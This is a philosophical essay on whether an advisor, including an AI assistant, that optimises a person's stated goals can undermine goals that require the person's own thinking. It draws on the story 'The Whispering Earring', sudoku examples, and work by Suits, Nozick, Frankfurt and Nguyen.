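# Whether an Advisor That Optimises Your Stated Goals Can Undermine Them

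## The question and the story behind it

Some goals depend on who does the thinking. A person starts a sudoku, a puzzle in which digits fill a grid without repeating in any row, column or box, and says that they want to solve it. A tutor then fills in the whole grid correctly, and the person gets nothing they wanted. The tutor took the request literally and met it faster than the person could have, without being hostile or mistaken.

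Whether good advice can do this in general, and not only with a puzzle, depends on the difference between two kinds of goal. The *stated goal* is what a person says or shows they want, in the form the advisor receives it ("help me finish this sudoku"). The *real goal* is what the person wants for its own sake in the case at hand, whether or not they have said it. In the sudoku example, the person wants to work the puzzle out themselves. An *advisor* is any person, device or AI system that recommends actions or supplies answers and is better at finding them than the person being advised.

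A gap between the stated and the real goal often does no harm, because many goals are *end-state goals*, which are met whenever the world ends up a certain way, however it got there. Somebody with a leaking roof wants a dry house and does not mind who works out where the leak is. Solving the sudoku is a *cognition-defined goal*, which is met only if the person's own thinking did, or can do, a specified part of the work. The sudoku requires the person to have done the thinking, while mastering a science requires being able to work through its problems, an ability that correct results from someone else do not provide.

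### "The Whispering Earring"

A reader of "The Whispering Earring", a very short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, raised the question in this form. Alexander published the story on his LiveJournal on 3 October 2012, in the post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012). It describes a small topaz tetrahedron on a gold wire that whispers into its wearer's ear. Its first words are always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this advice, the earring never repeats it and begins to help with everything else.

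All its later advice takes the same form, and all of it is right. Alexander means that the advice is always better than what the wearer would have come up with alone. It is not always the best advice possible, and it will not necessarily make the wearer a king. The earring tells wearers what will make them happiest, even if that means doing a poor job at work and spending the rest of the day in bed, and does not push some foreign aim.

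At first the earring advises only on major life decisions. As it gets to know the wearer, it moves on to bedtimes and to breakfast, where it suggests exactly what the wearer wanted without knowing it. Finally it switches to its native language, a rapid stream of hisses and clicks that correspond to single muscle movements, such as contracting the biceps about thirty-five percent of the way or articulating the letter p. With habit, the muscles follow the clicks as automatically as a person jumps at a shout. Seen from outside, the wearer usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. A chronicle within the story covers 274 past wearers and records no one who regretted obeying the earring or who disobeyed it without regret.

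Then a visitor named Kadmi Rachumion investigates. He confirms that the earring gave everybody the same first advice. He questions the local priests, who eventually admit they knew from the wearers' burials that the neocortex, the part of the brain usually associated with language and deliberation, had wasted away, while the lower parts that handle reflexes had swollen. He puts the earring on, talks with it for two hours, takes it off, and recommends keeping it in the treasury's deepest vault. A commentator ends the story with the proverb that one must never take the shortest path between two points.

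Most warnings about advisors concern ones that give wrong answers or serve somebody else. Alexander stipulates that the earring does neither, so whatever went wrong for the wearers happened while they were getting good advice. He is less clear about what the earring aims at, which is the wearer's happiness in one passage and "whatever your goals at that moment may be" in another. These aims differ for anyone who wants something besides being happy.

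In *Piercing My Ear for the Whispering Earring*, the blogger jefftk (2026) does not expect AI systems ever to be always right, as the magic earring is, but argues that they don't have to be. He says a person is in the wearer's position as soon as they can no longer improve on the advice they get. He does not think he is there yet, because he and the AI systems he works with still catch each other's mistakes.

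### What the readers asked

In the first objection under Scott Alexander's post, a reader called celandine13 was not sure they even cared about the wasted brains, since somebody was living the successful, well-loved life and it hardly mattered who. This objection treats a good life as an end-state goal. Alexander replied by asking whether you would voluntarily swallow a parasitic worm that eats your brain, absorbs your goals and then lives about the same life you would have lived, only better. Anyone who hesitates wants something that the description of the resulting life leaves out.

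Douglas Scheinberg, writing on 4 October, gave a more everyday account of what that something might be. He compared the earring to a video game walkthrough, a guide that lists every step needed to finish the game, and said that figuring things out is more fun. He could imagine wanting to *ask* the earring now and then, but not having it tell him everything all the time. A chess program could also pick better moves than he could, but playing them "would be boring, be cheating, or both". Years later, a reader of another essay on the story, *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, similarly wrote that if the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen copies the moves of the chess program Stockfish, "he will win more games, but he will play less chess."

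Scheinberg's complaint about fun is a weaker objection to the earring than it seems. An earring that tracks happiness would notice that he enjoys figuring things out and would keep quiet during the game. The problem is more serious when the thinking matters to the person for reasons other than pleasure.

One such reason is growth. A reader called pktechgirl asked whether the earring helps or hinders it. She wrote that if her ability to make decisions would stop improving with the earring but keep improving without it, it was no wonder that the earring told her to take it off. If she learned faster with it, it was a learning aid and she would consider it. The earring promises advice that is always better than the wearer's own idea, but this compares the advice only with her judgement at that moment. The advice could be better than her judgement every day for ten years and still be worse than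 the judgement she would have developed through ten years of practice. If her judgement declines from lack of use, the promise also becomes easier to keep, because the advice is being compared with worse ideas.

An anonymous reader put the question in its general form in a comment at 8 p.m. UTC on 4 October, asking what happens if your goals "are defined in terms of your cognition". In the reader's first example, the reader wants to be a famous and successful scientist, where "successful" means having actual, unparalleled mastery of the field. In the second, the reader wants to solve a sudoku and counts it as solved only after doing the thinking personally, without spoilers. The reader asked what the earring could advise in such cases, was sure it could say something useful, and added that there might be no problem at all if the advice left the benefit of the mental exercise intact. The reader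 thus left open whether the earring would undermine such goals, and raised the question of what would have to be true for it to serve them.

The reader then offered two ways to take the story. On one, the earring never serves your "real" goals, only "second or third order subgoals", and its opening advice was a warning about this. A *subgoal* is something a person wants because it serves a further goal, and a *second-order subgoal* is a subgoal of a subgoal. (This differs from Harry Frankfurt's *second-order desires*, which are desires about which desires to have.) For example, a student who wants to master a science has the subgoal of working through its hard problems. For that she wants the correct answer to each problem so that she can check her working, which is a second-order subgoal. An advisor that gives her the answer fully serves the second-order subgoal, but does nothing for her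 mastery of the science if she then skips the working.

On the other reading, the story warns against defining goals so loosely that becoming "a brainless puppet of an alien horror" would accomplish them, and the advisor is not at fault. If "successful scientist" means a person with prizes and a long list of papers, a puppet can be one, and someone who dislikes that result should have stated a different goal.

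The two readings imply different remedies. If the earring considers only subgoals, the remedy is an advisor that can also consider what they are for. If people define their goals badly, a better advisor may not help much, because it would still pursue the goals as stated, and people would have to define them better themselves. The story doesn't settle which diagnosis is right. Both could be, since the student may ask for the wrong thing and also have an advisor that never considers the purpose of the request.

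### The argument in steps

The worry that the two readings share can be written as an argument:

1. Some goals require the person's own thinking.
2. The advisor receives only a stated goal.
3. It is possible to meet the stated goal without that thinking.
4. A capable advisor takes the most effective route to the stated goal.
5. So a capable advisor can meet the stated goal and undermine the real one.

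The sudoku example shows that some goals require the person's own thinking, though little is lost when the goal is only to solve a puzzle. The claim matters mainly because of learning. According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), a paper that proposes a single criterion of intelligence for people and machines, the capacities people value may consist in carrying out a certain process. If so, a tool that carries out the process for someone still acquiring the capacity saves them effort but also takes away the activity that creates the capacity. The argument about advisors doesn't need this strong thesis about what a capacity is, only the weaker claim that people get good at things by doing them.

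Moral judgement may belong here too. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human intellect, considers the objection that even a sound AI moral advisor would deliver the end result of ethical reasoning "on a plate", so the person's own capacity to reason would not improve and might weaken from lack of practice. Such an advisor could still serve someone with the end-state goal of doing the right thing, but not someone who wants to *become* a person of good judgement.

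The advisor receives only a stated goal because it cannot see the person's real goal directly. It sees only a request, a habit, or a pattern of past choices. Usually this is good enough. A finished grid normally shows that somebody has done some solving, and a correct answer that somebody has understood the problem. Each is a *proxy*, something people measure or pursue in place of the real goal because the two usually go together. Without an advisor, the person can finish the grid only by thinking. Once an advisor offers another way, a finished grid is little evidence that the person has done any thinking.

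The premise about the most effective route should be weakened, because Alexander says outright that the earring's advice is not always the best possible. The argument needs only the premise that bypassing the person's thinking works better, often enough, than relying on it. This is likely because the advisor is better than the person at finding answers, which is also why it was worth consulting. If the aim is a correct answer soon, waiting for the person to find it takes longer and risks error, and these disadvantages grow as the advisor improves. In the earring's last stage, the wearer would fill in the sudoku correctly by following instructions for each muscle contraction, without working out the digits herself.

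The conclusion is only that an advisor *can* undermine the goals it optimises. An advisor might also meet your stated goal while leaving the thinking to you, as plenty of ordinary teaching does.

### Three ways to undermine a goal

"Undermine" covers three kinds of damage, which call for different evidence.

An advisor *defeats* a goal when it leaves the goal unmet. The tutor with the pencil completely defeats the person's goal of solving that sudoku, but the harm is small because there is another puzzle on the next page and the person is still just as able to solve it.

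An advisor *erodes* a goal when the person loses the ability to meet it. A programmer who hands all her debugging to an AI assistant may be unable to trace a fault on her own after a year. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the loss of skills through AI assistants, describes this loss as partial and gradual. Erosion is hard to see while she has the assistant, because her bugs still get fixed. It shows in *unassisted performance*, which is how well a person does a task once the help is gone. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites one such test, in which students who had lost their tool scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

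An advisor *replaces* a goal when the person stops wanting it. For example, a student who starts a course wanting to understand proofs, but has the advisor write them for her, may come to want only the finished problem sets. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of personal goals that an AI system wrote for people, reports that people are less motivated when they delegate the writing. Lower motivation may be an early stage of replacement, but it is not yet a changed goal, so the study makes replacement plausible without demonstrating it.

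Replacement would also explain the most reassuring fact in the story, that the chronicle contains no wearer who regretted obeying. People regret losing something only if they still want it, so a wearer who had stopped caring about thinking for herself would report no regret. Neither would a wearer who had lost nothing, so we can't tell from the records which happened.

Three replies to the argument recur. The first is that a perfect advisor would see why the person had picked up the puzzle and would leave the grid alone. The second, which *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* uses to defend the earring, is that the advisor's thinking may count as the person's own, in which case nobody has bypassed the person's thinking. The third is that the choice belongs to the person. *AI as IA* points out that people need not obey any device blindly, and the wearer in the story kept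 the earring on after hearing that it would be better to take it off.

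## Goals that include one's own thinking

All three replies assume that some goals require the person's own thinking. You can identify these goals by asking whether you would still have what you wanted if somebody else had produced the same result. You would with the leaking roof, but not with the sudoku.

This *substitution test* also picks out goals that aren't about thinking. A woman who wants to run a marathon can't send somebody else, and neither can a father who wants to be at his daughter's wedding. A goal is cognition-defined only if what the substitute takes away is the person's own thinking.

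Asking the question about each step shows which thinking matters. The sudoku solver wants to work out for herself that the 7 in the middle box can only go in its top left cell, but she doesn't mind who printed the grid and probably doesn't mind who checks the finished rows for duplicates. A physicist may let a computer do her integrals as long as she chooses the model herself, but a student in a first calculus course who hands over the same integrals defeats the purpose of the course. The "specified part of the work" in the definition therefore varies from person to person, and each person specifies it, usually without saying so.

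The thinking doesn't have to be deliberate. The anonymous reader who raised the sudoku question under Scott Alexander's story also said that someone who tried to catch a ball using only the higher-level cognition they consider "me" would fail utterly. Similarly, a practised sudoku solver often sees where a digit goes before she can give the reason, and she would still say she solved the puzzle herself.

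### End states and histories

Write the history of a piece of work as

h = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ)

where each s is the state of the thing the person is working on (here the grid) and each a is a step, including who took it and on what grounds. A goal gives every history a value V(h). For an end-state goal, V(h) = v(sₙ), so only the last state matters and two histories that end alike have the same value. A cognition-defined goal gives different values to at least two histories that end in the same state, and the difference comes from the person's own thinking.

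Here are four histories of one sudoku, all ending in the same correct grid. The values are only illustrative.

| History | How the grid became full | Value if she wants a full grid | Value if she wants to solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | She deduces every digit | 1 | 1 |
| One hint | A friend tells her one digit and she deduces the rest | 1 | 0.9 |
| Copied answer | She copies the solution from the back page | 1 | 0 |
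| Guesswork | She writes in digits on a hunch and they happen to be right | 1 | 0 |

An advisor that knows only that someone wants a completed puzzle grid has no reason to prefer careful reasoning to copying the solution from the back page, which is quicker.

Guesswork gets a zero because the guesser lacks competence. The substitution test doesn't explain this, since nobody else touched the grid. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) illustrates the need for competence with a lottery. Buying the ticket leads to the win, and winning is exceptionally difficult, but the winner achieved nothing because the win was luck. For Bradford, competence is a form of knowledge, and the guesser doesn't know why the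 7 belongs where she put it. Someone who tries out a digit to see whether a contradiction follows does know why the digit stays. A cognition-defined goal of this kind thus has two conditions: the person's thinking does the specified part of the work, and the result is right because of that thinking.

The economist Amartya Sen draws a related distinction in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). He separates *culmination outcomes*, which are final results alone, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which include how the result came about and who chose it. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host steered her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't dash for it herself. She ends up in the same chair either way, so her preferences are inconsistent under a theory that considers only final results. Sen argues that they are consistent if they are about comprehensive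 outcomes. The sudoku solver is consistent in the same way, although, unlike the guest, she would rather nobody chose for her.

The solver wants to have solved the puzzle, not just to remember solving it. Someone could object that the past matters only through the traces it leaves, so perhaps she values a final state that includes her memory. But memories can be false. If a flatmate filled in the grid and a hypnotist then convinced her that she had done it, she would have the same memory as a real solver. On learning the truth, she would say that she had been wrong all along to think she had solved it.

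### Exercise, ability and understanding

A goal that includes one's own thinking can require *exercise* (doing the thinking now), *ability* (being able to do such thinking later without help), or *understanding* (grasping why the answer is right). These often occur together, because people who do the thinking tend to become able to do it again and to see why it works. But help can damage one without affecting the others.

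Someone who has solved a thousand sudokus and copies the next solution from the back page misses the exercise but loses almost none of her ability. Suppose instead that a friend interrupts her halfway through a puzzle to teach her that if two cells in a row can hold only a 3 or an 8, no other cell in that row can hold either. This spoils part of the puzzle but makes her better at sudoku. Whether the friend has helped depends on whether the solver wanted to finish this puzzle on her own or to improve.

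A student can learn to reproduce a proof without understanding it. Suppose her homework is to prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. She assumes that it equals p/q in lowest terms, so p² = 2q². Then p is even, say p = 2r, which gives q² = 2r². So q is even too, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. An advisor could drill her until she can write this out from memory and answer the exam question. It could test her understanding by asking why the same proof fails for the square root of 4, which is 2. There p² = 4q² still makes p even, but substituting p = 2r gives only q² = r², which doesn't force q to be even. A student who has only memorised the steps may not find where the proof fails.

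If an advisor writes the proof and explains it well, the student may understand it perfectly and still be unable to find the next one. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Some hold that understanding is worth having even when it has no use. Whiting reports in *Epistemic value and achievement* that, on Pritchard's account, understanding is valuable for its own sake because it is a kind of achievement. If so, a student who wants to know *why* the square root of 2 is not a fraction may have no further purpose that an advisor could serve instead.

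For the would-be master scientist, ability and understanding matter most, but *mastery* also covers things that are hard to put into a request. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* lists seven features of the process by which people work things out, including trial and revision, tolerating not knowing, and deciding which problems are worth investigating. The paper argues that this kind of judgement forms slowly and largely without explicit instruction, through the difficult work that capable assistants make most tempting to hand over. In medical education, *never-skilling* is the worry that trainees who rely on AI from the beginning will never develop a skill. Such a trainee has no ability to lose, so in this report's terms the advisor defeats her goal of becoming skilled but erodes nothing. The paper leaves it unclear whether similar harms extend to skills that people have already built.

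Code written for work often serves a plain end-state goal. A developer who has to deliver an invoice export by Friday will be glad if a colleague offers to write it, and she can be equally glad if an AI assistant writes it. But if she is on call when the export breaks at night, she needs to understand this particular program. If she is a junior who took the job partly to learn, she also needs to be able to write the next one. The task is the same in each case, so the advisor can't tell from it alone which kind of goal it is serving.

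Ability doesn't fit the formal definition as neatly as exercise does. What a person can do is a fact about her brain at the end of the history, so if we count her brain as part of the final state, mastery becomes an end-state goal. A pill that turned her into an expert physicist overnight would then meet that goal. This is why s in the formula above covers only the thing she is working on. To capture ability, we can continue the history past the finished work until she faces a new problem alone. Two histories with the same finished work can then differ in value because of what she can do next.

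No such pill exists, so in practice ability depends on exercise. *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, which holds that intelligence itself is a process, uses the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's term *weak equivalence* for two systems that give the same outputs, however they work inside. The person who copies a grid and the person who works it out are weakly equivalent, but they would not meet the paper's own standard of *strong equivalence*, which requires the processes to match on the seven features.

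The thesis is partly true by definition, because the paper uses "intelligence" to mean the activity of exercising mental capacities, and explicitly not a stored competence. Its example about learning is that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading completed proofs. This is fair if it means that reading alone isn't enough, though hardly anyone learns to prove theorems without reading many proofs. The paper also offers a usable rule, which is that the person should keep the work of producing, attempting and revising. The rule fits the student's proof well, but following it would waste the time of the developer who just needs the export.

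### Why anyone would choose the slower route

Someone who wants to fill in a puzzle grid without looking at the solution cares about how it gets filled in, not only about the end state. The philosopher Bernard Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, argued that this structure is what makes something a game. On his account, a game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or being first across a line. Its rules prohibit the most efficient means of reaching that goal, and the players accept the rules just because doing so makes the activity possible. In later work, quoted in Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, Suits put this more briefly, describing playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

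In a dialogue by Suits, Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert and is puzzled by a rule against going through B, which is the quickest way. He asks Jones, who is also on his way to C, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses. He explains that he has no particular interest in being at C and that his overriding goal is "to get from A to C without going through B", preferably before Robinson does. Jones is in a race, which Smith has mistaken for an ordinary journey. An advisor that knows only that Jones is heading for C will make the same mistake and recommend going through B.

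Suits also argues that someone who ignores a rule of skill, such as keeping your eye on the ball, plays the game badly, while someone who breaks one of the rules that make up the game isn't playing it at all. Shooting a boxing opponent through the head would keep him down for a count of ten, but it wouldn't win the match. By the same reasoning, someone who copies the solution to a sudoku hasn't solved it, even badly.

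The previous section's argument was only that bypassing the person's thinking often works better. The problem is worse in a game, because the rules exclude the most efficient means by definition. An advisor that looks for the most efficient way to fill the grid is therefore looking for what the player has ruled out. Hints are less clear-cut. Suits notes that players of a new and difficult game often agree to relax the rules, and that the game disappears only if they allow every means. A beginner who lets a friend give her one digit has relaxed the rules but is still playing.

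Homework looks like a game and isn't one. The student also refuses a more efficient means, since she could look the proof up in a minute. But she refuses it because copying would leave her unable to do the next proof. Suits regards that as the ordinary reason for ruling something out, namely that it has further consequences one doesn't want. He gives nuclear weapons as an example, which win battles efficiently and which nations still avoid because of what else they do. If copying had no bad consequences for her learning, the student would lose her reason to avoid it, and the sudoku player would keep hers. (Some people also take up an end in the first place for the sake of the effort it demands.)

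A scientist's work isn't a game either, because nobody put the obstacles there on purpose, so Bradford's account of achievement fits it better. Her explanation of why achievements are worth having is more controversial. She draws on *perfectionism*, the view that exercising characteristically human capacities is good in itself. She counts the will among these capacities, and overcoming difficulty takes will, so she concludes that difficulty makes an achievement valuable. Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) grants that much of this view is right but disputes it. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) interprets difficulty competitively instead, but it does hold that achievements are good for the achiever independently of the product's value, which is all that the argument about advisors requires.

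The dispute still matters for how much help is harmless. If effort is what makes the activity valuable, every hint takes some of that value away, because it makes the task easier. But a hint that gets the person past a dull step may take nothing away if the value lies in competence or understanding. This second view seems closer to how people treat their own puzzles. A smudged printout makes a sudoku take more effort, but few solvers would feel they had gained anything from it. Cognition-defined goals also include more than achievements, because they need not be difficult. An expert who does an easy sudoku on the train achieves very little but would still rather do it herself.

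### Goals that fail when one aims at them

This problem is similar to an older puzzle about goals, but distinct from it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described *states that are essentially by-products*, which a person can't bring about by trying. For example, an insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and someone who sets out to be spontaneous won't be.

Trying harder to solve a sudoku generally helps, but you can't hand the task over, because the point is to solve it yourself. Trying harder to fall asleep can keep you awake, but someone else can help, as when a doctor prescribes a pill or a parent sings a lullaby, and people don't mind that they didn't fall asleep by their own efforts. An advisor that wants to help an insomniac should therefore take the matter out of her hands, perhaps without telling her what it is doing, but it would defeat the purpose of a sudoku if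 it took that over too.

Elster's idea does apply to the *enjoyment* of solving. The fun depends on thinking about the grid, and someone who keeps checking whether she is having fun is probably not thinking much about the grid.

### Whether the goal is really pleasure or practice

A sceptic can accept everything so far and say that these goals are really for something else. Perhaps the solver wants a pleasant experience, and solving is how she gets it, or perhaps she wants to be good at something later. In either case the thinking would be a means, and a sufficiently good advisor could in principle replace it.

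The standard reply to the claim about pleasure is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates your brain to give you any experiences you like, and you can't tell them from real ones. If experience were all that mattered, you would have no reason not to plug in. Nozick thought people do have reasons. The first is that we want to *do* certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

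Studies of how many people share his reaction have given mixed results. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to disconnect, compared with 13% of those told that they were really in a maximum security prison. He concluded that much of the reluctance to plug in is a preference for the status quo. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later compared the classic machine with pills. About 29% of their participants would enter the machine, 53% would take a pill for pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their capabilities.

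So quite a few people will accept artificial pleasure if it comes in a convenient form, and Nozick can't speak for everybody. But the premise here is only that *some* goals require the person's own thinking, and a narrower case tests it better than a machine that replaces a whole life. Suppose a pill gave you the satisfaction of having just solved a hard sudoku, along with a convincing memory of doing it. Somebody who would be just as happy with the pill has an experience goal, and the advisor is no threat to it. Somebody who would take the pill for fun but still want to solve the puzzle has both kinds of goal. The pleasure also seems to depend on the goal that the sceptic wants to explain away, since people who don't care whether they solve a sudoku don't usually enjoy solving one.

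Nozick's less famous *result machine* is closer to the earring. It produces in the world any result that you would have produced. The cured patients and finished bridges would be real, which answers the complaint that the experience machine is fake. A doctor who wants her patients to recover ought to switch it on at once. The sudoku player and the would-be master scientist gain nothing from it, and Nozick thought such machines disturb us because they live our lives for us. I think the doctor's attitude is right for most goals, and the thought experiment is useful mainly for identifying the exceptions.

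The claim about future skill fails for a different reason. Suits points out that a good golf swing is useless outside golf, and that chess resembles military strategy about as much as golf resembles chopping wood. He suggests that people play to realise capacities they have little or no chance to use in ordinary life. That is a reason to use those capacities now, whether or not they will be useful later. A man solving what he knows is the last sudoku of his life cannot be practising for later ones, but he would still object if a nurse filled in the grid to help him.

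The sceptic is largely right about the student and the scientist, who do want a future skill. But an advisor that writes the student's proofs all year still undermines her goal, because she won't have the skill herself when she takes the exam.

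## Stated goals and what they are for

People tend to ask for the immediate step without saying what it is for, either because the purpose seems obvious or because they aren't thinking about it at the time. For example, a student who asks for a proof rarely mentions that she will have to write the next one alone.

### From "keep my mind sharp" to "what goes here?"

Suppose a retired accountant does a sudoku every morning because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that it keeps her mind sharp. This morning she gets stuck on one cell and asks an advisor, "What goes here?" The advisor correctly tells her that it is a 7. This table lists her four goals, each of which served the one above it.

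| Place in the chain | What she wants | After she hears "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Real goal | To keep her mind sharp | Not served |
| Subgoal | To solve this puzzle by reasoning | Not met for this cell |
| Second-order subgoal | To get this cell right | Met |
| Third-order subgoal | To know which digit goes here | Met |

The advisor's help gets the cell right but doesn't help her solve the puzzle by reasoning. On other mornings, a correct cell brings her closer to that goal, but only because she gets it right by reasoning. Meeting a subgoal reliably helps with the goal above it only if every likely way of meeting the subgoal does so, and the advisor has just added a way that doesn't.

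Being told a single digit leaves her with most of the puzzle still to solve. But a sudoku usually has about fifty empty cells, and she can ask the same question about each one. If the advisor answers correctly every time, she will have nothing left to solve.

This makes sense of the anonymous reader's 2012 suggestion that the earring serves only "second or third order subgoals". The accountant gets the digit and the correct cell, which are her third- and second-order subgoals, and nothing above them. The earring's advice also moves down such chains as it gets to know the wearer, leaving the wearer less and less to work out. But the suggestion doesn't hold for every goal. If the accountant has a leaking roof, an advisor that is asked only "which sealant?" can still serve her real goal.

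### What an advisor can tell from a request

The premise that an advisor receives only a stated goal matters because people can state the same goal for many different reasons. A puzzle editor checking a grid before it goes to print might ask what goes in a particular cell, and so might a father who wants to know whether his daughter got it right. For both of them, "7" is the right answer.

An advisor that has watched the accountant for a year can draw on her behaviour as well as her words, but her behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. If she asks for a digit whenever she gets stuck, she may want mental exercise and give in to temptation, or she may enjoy the easy cells and find the hard ones a nuisance. She may not have worked out which herself. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, points out that people often settle on an end by getting used to aiming at it, sometimes without realising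 it.

So the advisor has to guess her real goal. Asking her would improve the guess, but in the middle of a puzzle she may sincerely say she just wants the digit.

### Second-order subgoals and second-order desires

The order of a subgoal is its distance from the real goal along a chain of means, whereas the order of a desire depends on what the desire is about. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, describes how people step back from their own desires and approve or disapprove of them. For example, a man may want to act from warmth and generosity but find that harsh envy moves him instead. Frankfurt calls a person's will free when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

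Getting the cell right is a second-order subgoal for the accountant, but her desire to get it right is first-order, because it is about a cell. Suppose she also wishes that hard cells made her curious rather than impatient. That wish is a second-order desire, because it is about which desire moves her, and she may have it without seeing it as a step towards anything else. When the advisor gives her the digit, it satisfies the second-order subgoal but also gratifies the impatience she would rather not have.

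Frankfurt also gives a reason to mind losing a goal, even if one wouldn't regret the loss afterwards. He distinguishes merely wanting something, like an idle urge to flick away a crumb, which one wouldn't mind losing, from caring about it. Someone who cares about something wants to keep wanting it, and tries to revive the desire if it fades. If the accountant cares about her puzzles, she has a reason today to avoid an advisor that would leave her indifferent to them in a year.

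### Means that cause an end and means that are part of it

A train ride gets you to a city but is not part of being there, so if all you want is to be in the city, you lose nothing by taking a faster train. Reasoning is a different kind of means to solving a sudoku, because it is part of solving it.

Schmidtz illustrates the same difference with a two-mile run. If he runs to be healthy, the run is an *instrumental end*, pursued for what it leads to. If he runs because he wants some aerobic exercise, the run is a *constitutive end*, because running the two miles is getting the exercise. He adds that he could ride his stationary bicycle instead, and could choose between the two by asking which is easier on his knees or whether the noise would bother the neighbours.

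So people can swap constitutive means too, as long as the replacement is another case of the same thing. Riding the bicycle counts as exercise, but taking a taxi around the same two miles doesn't. Similarly, an advisor can suggest that the accountant look along the row for a while instead of the box, since she would still be doing the reasoning.

The same activity can both cause an end and be part of it. The accountant's reasoning causes the right digit to end up in the cell, and it is also part of her solving the puzzle. An advisor that considers only the cell will find a faster way to fill it. The digit will be just as correct, but she will lose her part in solving the puzzle. Even a train ride can be part of the end for a traveller who chose the slow line through the mountains for its views, though she asks for her ticket in the same words as everybody else, so her request doesn't show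 that the ride matters to her.

The top link in the accountant's chain is again causal. If all she really wants is a sharp mind, an advisor could reasonably persuade her to learn Portuguese instead of doing sudoku, provided she did the learning herself.

### Wanting to win for the sake of the effort

Some people want the result mainly because of the work it makes them do. In *Games and the art of agency*, C. Thi Nguyen starts from Suits's account of games and separates two motives for playing them. In *achievement play*, people want to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as money or honour. In *striving play*, they take on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. A player can have both motives.

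Nguyen once took up racquetball with his spouse for their health and enjoyment. He imagines that they are evenly matched and that a friendly professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player, who values winning itself, should accept. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse because the games would become lopsided and stop being fun, even though he tries as hard as he can to win during a game. The professional is a well-meaning advisor who sees Nguyen trying to win and offers to help him win more often, but the lessons would spoil the enjoyment he plays for.

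An advisor that treats reaching a goal as the benefit and effort as a drawback will look for the easiest way to reach it. In striving play, however, the player wants to win because trying to win takes effort, so the player loses the benefit if the advisor removes the effort.

It doesn't follow that the advisor should give her as much effort as possible. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father free cash in order to bankrupt him again. The boy had missed that people have to pursue winning almost as if it mattered for its own sake while they play, or they would put off every victory to make the game last. An advisor that hid the accountant's last digit to prolong her morning would be making the same mistake.

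This is also why a player's own words can mislead. Before a chess game she can explain that she plays because the calculations are interesting, but during it she puts that out of her mind and wants to win. Nguyen calls such goals *disposable ends*, which people take up temporarily and then drop. He compares them to the green tokens that players fight over during a board game and then sweep into a plastic bag. If she consults an advisor in the middle of a game, she will tell it that she wants to win, not that she plays for the interesting calculations.

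The pattern extends beyond games. Camp, discussing Nguyen's account, notes that people regularly take up hobbies like knitting, kickboxing or cooking for their health. Similarly, the accountant has no use for a full grid, but trying to fill one makes her think.

Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, begins with the familiar view that a means gets its value from some desirable end outside it. The title suggests that an end people want for its own sake can also be useful to them. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, reports that Frankfurt developed this idea in that later book, where he argues that final ends matter partly because reaching them is good, but also because having them gives importance and meaning to what we do. Frankfurt adds that useful activity has intrinsic value precisely because it is useful.

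Frankfurt claims that useful activity always has some value in itself. Moran doubts that this fits with Frankfurt's warning against a life in which everything is merely a means, since nobody could live such a life if the claim were true. The claim would also mean that an advisor takes away something of value whenever it does useful work for somebody, even mending their roof. Perhaps it does, but a person with a leaking roof will usually give that up gladly. Frankfurt's more plausible claim is that ends give people something worthwhile to do, so an advisor that achieves an end for them may also leave them without that activity.

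### Whether instrumental goals protect what they are for

Perhaps the advisor doesn't need to know the real goal, as long as it remembers that there is one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, make a similar argument about AI systems. Their example is somebody who cares only about baking one chocolate cake, and so doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But there is no cocoa powder in the cupboard, so getting some becomes an instrumental goal. Melting the oven or breaking the eggs in the rush to the shop would be a problem, because the cake still needs them. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with an implicit constraint not to make the other subgoals much harder.

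A chef in a restaurant has more constraints. She doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that any dish might need. Other chefs work beside her, so she also puts the eggs back where they will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell propose an AI system whose goals would all be of this kind. It would look after things that are useful for most purposes, such as clean plates and free counter space in a kitchen, and would keep its own behaviour predictable and easy to inspect. They think this would make it *corrigible*, which roughly means that it wouldn't obstruct people who wanted to correct it.

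An advisor with these constraints would be better than one that aimed only to get the cell right, but it could still tell the accountant the digit. Knowing the 7 doesn't make any other cell harder to fill in, and probably makes several easier. Telling her would break a constraint only if the advisor's list of her subgoals included working out this cell herself, which is the one she didn't mention. The chef's habit of sharing information doesn't help either, because everybody in the kitchen benefits from knowing where the eggs are, but telling the accountant the digit spoils the puzzle.

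The constraints work better against erosion, because the ability to reason is useful for almost any goal and an advisor could protect it without knowing what a particular person wants it for. The advisor would have a reason not to write the student's proofs all year, even if it had no reason to withhold a single digit from the accountant.

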